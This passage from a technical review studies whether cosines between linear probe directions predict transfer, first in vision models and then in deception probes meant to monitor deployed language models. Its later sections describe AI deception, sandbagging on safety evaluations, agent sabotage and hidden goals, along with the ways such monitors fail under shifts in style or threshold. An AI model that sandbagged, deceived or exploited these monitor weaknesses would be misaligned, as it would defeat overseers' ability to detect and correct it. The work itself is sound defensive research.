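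Many transfer failures involve more than a change of scale. When the difference between the classes changes direction, classifiers' accuracy after the shift may not be linearly related to their accuracy before it. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) gives sufficient conditions for this linear relationship to break: a classifier has small margins and puts weight on nuisance features, and the shift moves those features against its weights.

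Baek and colleagues argue that agreement would reveal such a failure, because the largest deviation of agreement from the line grows with the largest deviation of accuracy. But their proof covers only one of the three terms in the deviation, and the other two could offset it. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023), an earlier theoretical paper, finds that the lines for accuracy and agreement have the same slope but can have different intercepts, which would bias every estimate.

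### The same concept in different settings

A model can represent a concept consistently within one kind of image but differently in another. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) tested 46 vision models on 10 concepts, such as the change from two to three or from clean to dirty. Each concept appeared in several settings, which for numbers were handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and rendered spheres.

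In each setting, they paired images showing one value of the concept with similar images showing the other, and subtracted the activations within each pair. The average of these differences is the concept's direction in that setting, and it equals the difference of class means however the images are paired. They then took the Euclidean cosine between each pair's difference and the direction from either the same setting (computed without that pair) or another setting, and averaged these cosines into a score.

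Within a setting, the score was significantly higher than for random pairs in 99.1% of tests. Between settings, that share fell to 52.2%, ranging from 18.3% for dry versus wet to 99.3% for dog versus horse. For two versus three, a vision transformer trained on labelled images failed 8 of its 12 tests between settings, while a CLIP model passed all 12.

These percentages depend partly on the amount of data. Seven of the concepts had only 30 images per value in each setting, compared with 100 for numbers, and the significance threshold was stricter for concepts with more settings. So a failed test doesn't show that the model uses unrelated directions.

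The scores also understate how well the directions agree, because the difference between two individual images includes much besides the concept. Let L be the length of the average difference, N the typical length of the unrelated part, and α the cosine between the two settings' directions. The score is then roughly

αL / √(L² + N²).

Dividing a score between settings by the score within the target setting gives an estimate of α. For the CLIP model, the score from fingers to digits was 0.23 and the score within digits was 0.66, which gives 0.35. From digits to fingers, the scores were 0.26 and 0.74, which again gives 0.35. The two estimates should match because the Euclidean cosine is symmetric.

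Sonthalia and colleagues also used each direction as a difference-of-means probe in the other settings, with a threshold based on five target images per value. Models with higher average scores between settings tended to have more accurate probes. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.77 for numbers, 0.66 for cleanliness and 0.53 for sunniness. A τ of 0.77 means that the score and the accuracy rank about 88% of pairs of models in the same order.

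This test compares different models, whereas the tests on language models compared many probe pairs within one model. That weakens this evidence for the Euclidean cosine, because a model that separates the classes more cleanly has a smaller N relative to L, which raises both its score and its probe accuracy even if α stays the same.

### Transfer between two rendered worlds

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, drew 10,000 scenes in each of two visual styles. Each scene contains four people and two animals, whose positions follow the same layout in both styles. The researchers trained linear regression probes on one style to read 12 position coordinates from DINOv3, a vision model that Meta trained without labels. They then tested the probes on the other style, after subtracting each style's mean activation.

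The correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.38 in one direction of transfer and 0.53 in the other. For the same network with random weights, it was 0.07 and 0.10. With activations averaged over image patches and a fixed penalty on the probe's weights, the correlation averaged 0.65 for the trained network and 0.23 for the random one. Within a single style, the corresponding figures were 0.91 and 0.51.

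Correlation ignores the scale of the predictions, and that scale transferred very badly. Without rescaling, R² was −58.8, so the mean squared error was about 60 times the variance of the positions. Rescaling the predictions on half of the target scenes raised R² to 0.16 and 0.31.

The earlier relation between the Mahalanobis cosine and a probe's correlation with binary labels also holds for regression probes. Let z be a position coordinate and r = S⁻¹Cov(h, z) the best linear probe for it on the target data. Since Cov(h, z) = Sr, a source probe w satisfies

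corr(wᵀh, z) = R · cos_S(w, r),

where R is the correlation between the best target probe's scores and z. DINOv3 probes had an R² of 0.91 within a style, so R is about 0.95, and the transfer correlations of 0.38 and 0.53 correspond to Mahalanobis cosines of roughly 0.40 and 0.56. These values are approximate because the correlations are averages over 12 coordinates and the probes had a penalty. The Euclidean cosine, being symmetric, cannot explain the difference between 0.38 and 0.53.

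Probes also transferred in some networks with random weights. CLIP averaged 0.34 with trained weights and 0.31 with random ones. ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, averaged 0.27 with trained weights and 0.46 with random ones. Kutluozen and colleagues leave ResNet-50 out of their main counts because its random version had uncalibrated normalisation. Objects occupy the same places in both styles, so a random network that preserves the rough layout of an image may give a probe enough information to transfer.

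The same paper includes a reverse test, which predicts the activations from the positions rather than the other way around. The fraction of the activations' variance that is linear in the positions was 0.18 for trained DINOv3 and 0.02 for the random network. A probe can be perfect even when this score is low. For example, if 12 of the 768 coordinates contain the positions, the other 756 contain unrelated variation, and all have variance 1, a probe can read every position exactly, but the reverse score is only 12/768, or 0.016.

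The reverse score depends on the coordinates, as the Euclidean cosine does. Shrinking the 756 unrelated coordinates pushes it towards 1 without changing what a probe can decode. Full whitening removes this dependence but limits the score to a maximum of 0.016. After whitening, the trained network scored 0.009 and the random one 0.006. Most of the roughly tenfold gap in the original scores therefore comes from how much variance the positions account for, and much less from how well a linear probe can decode them.

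The reverse score did not track transfer across trained models either. ResNet-50 had the highest reverse score (0.33) but a transfer correlation of 0.27, while the largest DINOv3 model had the lowest reverse score (0.17) and a transfer correlation of 0.48.

### Orthogonal concepts and unseen combinations

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect the directions of different concepts to be orthogonal under the Euclidean inner product. Compositional generalisation means recognising familiar concepts in new combinations, such as a red square after training on red circles and blue squares. The paper's theorem covers two-valued concepts and linear probes trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss. It assumes that probes trained on any permitted subset of the combinations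 classify all combinations correctly, and with the same probabilities whichever subset they were trained on. Each activation must then be a sum of one part per concept, and the directions of different concepts must be orthogonal.

The orthogonality comes from the max-margin classifier, which gradient descent approaches on separable data. Let u₁ be the activation direction for colour and u₂ the one for shape. Under the theorem's conditions, the max-margin probe for colour points along u₁. Its score must stay the same when only the shape changes, so u₁ᵀu₂ = 0.

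The probe points along u₁ because the max-margin classifier minimises the Euclidean length of w. If we whitened the activations before training, the probe would be proportional to S⁻¹u₁ and the condition would become u₁ᵀS⁻¹u₂ = 0. The inner product in the theorem depends on how we train the probes, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer the Euclidean inner product for probes trained in other ways.

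Trained models meet the conditions only partly. Uselis and colleagues projected activations from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families onto the span of the probes and whitened the result. Sums of concept parts then explained 40% to 60% of the variance, compared with 12% to 42% for a network with random weights. The average cosine between directions was 0.53 to 0.55 within a concept and 0.09 to 0.12 across concepts.

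Probes trained on 10% of the combinations were also more accurate on unseen combinations in models with a higher share of explained variance. This again compares whole models, so it doesn't show whether a cosine can predict which of one model's probes will transfer.

### Rotations between CLIP models

CLIP scores an image and a caption by the cosine between their final activations. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Low-Interaction-Rank Learning*, prove that the only changes of coordinates that preserve all these scores are rotations and reflections. The objection that cosines depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates is therefore weaker for CLIP's final layer than for a language model's.

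Zhao and Li also report that a single rotation relates independently trained CLIP models, and that whitening removes this rotation and exposes interpretable concept axes. If the relation were exact, a rotated probe would work equally well in the second model, but this would be transfer between models on the same images, not between datasets. In practice, whitening estimates the axes from a finite sample, and the error grows as neighbouring axes get closer in strength. Alpman and Altun found that whitening before alignment made transferred probes perform worse in language models.

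### Comparing inner products on vision models

The near-linear relationship between the Mahalanobis cosine and transfer AUROC remains untested on vision models. In June 2026, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte listed architectures other than language models as untested. None of the vision studies above compares two inner products as predictors of transfer.

*Covariance-aware Scoring* (2026) compares the ordinary cosine with a covariance-corrected score as ways to classify images in vision-language models. It shows that the lowest possible cosine between a difference of means and the corresponding Fisher discriminant is 2√κ/(κ + 1), where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest within-class variance. This is 0.20 when κ is 100. A large angle between the two directions means the covariance could matter, but it doesn't show which cosine would predict probe transfer better.

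The two rendered worlds would suit a direct test. Each has 5,000 training scenes for 768 coordinates, so overfitting would be a much smaller problem than in the language-model tests, which had more coordinates than examples. For regression probes, the exact relation above guarantees that the Mahalanobis cosine matches transfer on the data used to compute it, apart from the factor R. An experiment would show how well this match holds on new scenes and how much worse the Euclidean cosine does.

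## Predicting the transfer of deception probes

A developer who wants to monitor a deployed model for deception usually has a probe trained on staged lies, a lot of unlabelled text, and few or no confirmed lies from deployment. Without more confirmed lies, the developer can't train the reference probe needed to compute the Mahalanobis cosine. The developer can still compute the Euclidean cosine between probes from two existing datasets, but it tracked transfer poorly in the truthfulness tests.

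### How far deception probes have transferred

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes for Llama-3.3-70B on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, and on simple role-play. They tested them on more realistic deception, such as concealing insider trading or sandbagging on a safety evaluation. AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of unrelated chat, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. They still considered this performance insufficient for a robust defence.

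Probes transferred much worse in smaller models. A 2026 forum study used three of the same datasets to train and test probes on five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Mean AUROCs were 0.88 to 0.91 on held-out examples from the training dataset, but the mean over 30 transfers between datasets was 0.47. Probes trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging scored only 0.16 to 0.27, so they usually rated honest responses as more deceptive than deceptive ones. The 70B model had written all the responses, which may have made them less natural inputs for the small models.

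Such figures depend heavily on which tokens the activations are averaged over. In a follow-up on Llama-3.2-3B, the role-play probe's AUROC on sandbagging was 0.22 when averaging over the whole response and 0.58 when averaging over only the last four tokens. Any similarity score for these probes would also apply to only one way of averaging.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. AUROCs were at least 0.998 on clean data but fell sharply when the writing style changed, even when the topic stayed the same. Adding varied styles to the training data restored a mean AUROC of about 0.98 on styles the probes had not seen. The paper attributes failed transfer between domains to geometry, not to reading the wrong layer. A single direction reached only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes with five or more dimensions recovered the signal.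 A cosine between two directions could therefore miss much of the information that a probe with more dimensions would use.

More training data of one kind doesn't affect transfer the way more variety does. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to detect instructed lies in four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The networks' AUROC averaged 0.99 on that kind of lie and 0.67 on new kinds. Transfer held steady up to about 560 training transcripts and then declined, while performance on the original kind kept improving.

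Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) instead trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of data in *Telling FIBS*. Performance on new tasks improved as they added examples from every family, and their probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 at detecting sabotage by AI agents. The strongest probes were small transformers that take activations from many layers and tokens at once, so they have no single weight vector to compare by cosine similarity.

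Good transfer between topics can also be misleading. *Rift* (2026) reports an AUROC of 1.000 for all six transfers between three subject areas in a small Qwen model. But every example used the same prompt template, which *Rift* acknowledges the probe may have learned. A Mahalanobis cosine on those data would be high for the same reason.

A symmetric cosine also cannot explain why transfer works better one way than the other. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) reports Euclidean cosines between the activation directions for spontaneous and instructed deception in Llama-3.1-70B of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission. Probes trained on spontaneous deception had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception, while probes trained on instructed deception had an AUROC of 0.918 on spontaneous deception. Part of the difference arises because spontaneous deception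 is harder to detect, since even probes trained on it scored only 0.981 on further spontaneous data. The probes that scored 0.918 were also trained on a different token position.

### Removing components that do not transfer

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried to build a probe that transfers better, where "OOD" means out-of-distribution. They worked with Llama-3.1-8B and 231 role-play responses, of which 172 were deceptive. Their method has four steps:

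1. Rescale each coordinate to unit variance on the source data.
2. Find the principal components of the source activations and keep the 100 with the highest variance.
3. Choose a subset of these components.
4. Fit a logistic-regression probe to the source labels using only that subset, then test it on the target.

Step 3 is the difficult one. To see what was possible, Yoo and Skapars first used target labels to choose the components. A greedy search repeatedly added the component that most improved the AUROC on labelled target data, and stopped when no addition improved it by more than 0.001. It selected 8 to 15 components on average, depending on the target. The weights still came from the source, and the AUROCs below were measured on target examples that the search did not use.

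Yoo and Skapars then tried to choose components without any target data. For each component, they gave a language model the eight source examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. The model described how the two groups differed and rated from 1 to 10 how useful that contrast would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6, and they kept the 19 that scored 6 in two separate runs.

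| Components used | Insider-trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 chosen by interpretation | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

Interpretation raised the score on insider-trading reports from 0.706 to 0.881, closing 78% of the gap to 0.929. It closed 25% of the gap on sandbagging. On a third test, where the model must confirm or deny insider trading, the full probe already scored 0.874, which left little room for improvement.

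Neither the components with the largest source weights nor those that best separated the target classes worked reliably. The reason may be that a component must separate the classes in the same direction in the source and the target to help the probe transfer, and neither criterion ensures this. For example, suppose two coordinates are uncorrelated with variance 1 within each class, and the class means differ by (2, 1) in the source and (−2, 1) in the target. The source probe (2, 1) has an SNR of −1.34 on the target, which gives an AUROC of 0.17. The first coordinate has the largest source weight and separates the target classes best, but keeping only that coordinate lowers the AUROC to 0.08. Keeping only the second raises it to 0.76.

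This also makes the greedy result less surprising. Even if deception in the two datasets had nothing in common, about half of the 100 components would have source weights with the correct sign by chance, and a search guided by target labels could find them. The search had more than 10¹⁶ possible sets of 14 components to choose from. The interpreted components are better evidence of shared content because the language model had no access to target data.

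The interpretations were imperfect. Among the components that the greedy search chose for both harder targets, one contrasted denial with giving details and received a 6, and another contrasted medical leave with project status and received a 3.

### An inner product with zero weights

Choosing components amounts to giving all other directions zero weight. Let Π be the projection onto the chosen components and S the covariance of the target data. The matrix

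M = ΠSΠ

gives a cosine between two probes that ignores any difference along the discarded components. This cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores after we project the activations with Π. Strictly, M defines an inner product only within the chosen subspace, because a probe made entirely of discarded components has length zero.

If we ignore a component when comparing two probes, we also have to remove it from the probe we deploy. Otherwise, the probe can fail even when the cosine between the two is high.

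For a Fisher discriminant, removing a source principal component from the probe gives the same direction as refitting the probe without that component. The total source covariance is diagonal in the basis of the source principal components, so the probe's weight on component j is proportional to dⱼ/λⱼ, where dⱼ is the difference of class means along that component and λⱼ is the variance. This ratio doesn't depend on which other components we keep. For logistic regression, the equivalence is only approximate.

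Using fewer components also reduces overfitting, which could raise the AUROC whichever components we choose. *Grounding Probes* (2026) found this with probes for hallucination, meaning answers that the model's sources don't support. Projecting onto 512 principal components seemed to help at the default penalty, but tuning the penalty gave similar results without projection. Yoo and Skapars used a fixed penalty, but their 19 interpreted components did much better on the two harder targets than the 19 with the highest variance, so the number of components alone can't explain the gain. Comparing them with random sets of 19 would be a useful further check.

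### Directions from personas

In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) took their components from characters that a model was told to play, instead of selecting from the source data's components. Eight characters were deceptive, such as a spin doctor, and seven were honest, such as a whistleblower. They averaged Llama 3.2-3B's activations over each character's answers to ten questions about disclosing information to get one vector per character, and added a sixteenth vector for a default assistant.

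They projected the activations from each dataset onto the top three principal components of these vectors and trained probes on the three resulting numbers, which gave the other 3,069 dimensions zero weight. Across five deception datasets, this improved most transfers between datasets, especially the weakest, but it worsened some that were already strong and some results within a dataset. A similar method worked for sycophancy, and a combined set of characters helped probes transfer between deception and sycophancy.

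Either discarding directions that happen to help on one dataset or reducing overfitting would produce this pattern. Mahadik and Skapars compared their components with random directions and with the datasets' own principal components, but kept the penalty fixed. They also tried several families of characters before choosing these, so a test with new datasets would be more convincing.

### A misattributed result

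Mahadik and Skapars motivate their method with the claim that the geometry between probe directions predicts transfer. They credit this claim to *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), which doesn't test it. The result appears to come from Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, whom Mahadik and Skapars cite in the same sentence for a different point. So neither Mahadik and Skapars's persona study nor the paper by Natarajan and colleagues adds independent evidence that a cosine predicts transfer.

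Natarajan and colleagues studied how the instructions used in training affect a probe. They trained 2,000 probes, mostly by giving a model the same factual statements under honest and dishonest instructions. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.5% for the choice of facts. On one test of lies under pressure, a probe for Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 0.374 when trained with standard instructions and 0.697 when trained with instructions about giving convenient but false answers.

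They also correlated the scores of different probes over all their evaluation data and sorted the probes into five clusters. Within one cluster, which included probes for evasion, forgery and white lies, the correlations were 0.84 to 0.97. These correlations are Mahalanobis cosines between source probes, weighted by the covariance of the evaluation data, and can be computed without labels. Some of the correlation may come from differences between datasets. If two probes give higher scores to role-play than to quizzes, their scores will correlate even if neither can detect lies within either dataset.

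### Working without labels

The table shows what a developer can compute as they learn more about the target. Each row includes everything in the rows above it.

| Target data | What a developer can compute |
|---|---|
| Unlabelled responses | Covariance; mean and spread of a probe's scores; correlations between source probes |
| Some responses known to be honest | False-alarm rate at any threshold |
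| Labelled honest and deceptive responses | Transfer AUROC; share of lies caught; Mahalanobis cosine with a reference probe |

The covariance shows which axes account for most of the variation in a probe's scores. If v is a principal axis of the target data with variance λ, its share is λ(wᵀv)²/(wᵀSw). A developer could read the responses at either end of the axis with the largest share. If these responses differ mainly in length or format, the probe may be responding to that difference. This would apply Yoo and Skapars' interpretation step, which they used on source data, to unlabelled target data.

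Correlations between source probes can sometimes rule out good transfer. Let c be the correlation between two probes' scores, and a₁ and a₂ their unknown correlations with the true labels. Three such correlations are possible together only if

a₁² + a₂² + c² − 2a₁a₂c ≤ 1.

If c = 0, then a₁ and a₂ can't both exceed 0.707. If the classes are equally common and the scores are normally distributed, the probes therefore can't both have an AUROC above 0.92. If c = −0.5, their AUROCs can't both exceed 0.79. A high correlation doesn't guarantee that the probes work, because both might detect the same irrelevant feature.

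The rule is much weaker when lies are rare. If 1% of examples are lies, a good probe's correlation with the labels falls to about 0.2, as in the earlier example, and two such probes with unrelated errors would have a correlation of only about 0.04 with each other. Two good probes can therefore look unrelated on deployment data, where most examples are honest.

With three probes, we could even estimate each one's performance if their errors were uncorrelated within each class. Each pairwise correlation would then be the product of two correlations with the labels, so

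a₁ = √(c₁₂c₁₃/c₂₃).

If the pairwise correlations are c₁₂ = 0.56, c₁₃ = 0.48 and c₂₃ = 0.42, the formula gives 0.8 for the first probe, assuming it ranks lies above honest responses. But probes that read the same activations often make the same mistakes, which the formula counts as agreement about the truth.

### Using a few labelled lies

A few confirmed lies are more useful for testing a probe than for building a reference. With 10 lies and many honest responses, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.08 if the scores are normal with equal variances. This is small enough to distinguish 0.75 from chance (0.5), but not from 0.85.

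Labels can also help to choose between existing probes. Natarajan and colleagues picked the best of 16 probes on one half of each dataset, and the same probe was best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. Their halves contained from 27 to several hundred examples, so a choice based on ten lies would be less reliable.

Another option is to train a new probe on the target. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) tests this with 1 to 10 positive examples. Using hundreds or thousands of negative examples, instead of equal numbers of negatives and positives, raised the AUROC by about 0.05 on both spam and dishonesty. Adding negatives takes little extra work because honest responses are easy to collect.

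### Thresholds and rare lies

A probe can have a high AUROC on deployment data and still be a poor monitor, because a monitor needs a threshold. Suppose honest scores are normally distributed and we set the threshold 1.645 standard deviations above their mean, so that 5% of honest responses exceed it. If every score in deployment is one standard deviation higher, the threshold is 0.645 standard deviations above the new mean, and 26% of honest responses exceed it. This shift doesn't change the AUROC within the deployment data or the Mahalanobis cosine.

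The next table applies this to 100,000 responses, 100 of which are lies, using a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 and equal variance in both classes.

| Change in all scores | False alarms | Lies caught | Share of flagged responses that are lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 75 | 1.5% |
| Up one standard deviation | 25,900 | 95 | 0.4% |
| Down one standard deviation | 410 | 37 | 8% |

Even without a shift, most flagged responses would be honest because lies are so rare. A probe that catches 95% of lies with a 1% false alarm rate, the lower end of the results from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every 95 lies it caught. A developer would need to check the flagged responses with a slower, more accurate method.

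If nearly all responses are honest, the developer can reset the threshold without labelled lies by flagging the top 5% of unlabelled deployment scores, which keeps the false-alarm rate close to 5%. This fails if deception is common. If 20% of responses were lies, flagging 5% of responses would catch at most a quarter of the lies. Harmless text from elsewhere is a poor substitute for deployment data, since false alarms rose to about 30% in the earlier calibration test on harmful requests.

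Hollinsworth and colleagues reduce such shifts by changing the score. After a response, they add a question such as whether the model answered truthfully, and run the probe once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The score is the difference between the two results, so anything the context adds equally to both cancels out. In a test on models trained to have hidden goals, the method caught 94% of false denials with 3% false alarms, using thresholds set on the original kind of data. The method still had to be adjusted for each setting, because long agent transcripts caused false alarms unless the question was more specific.
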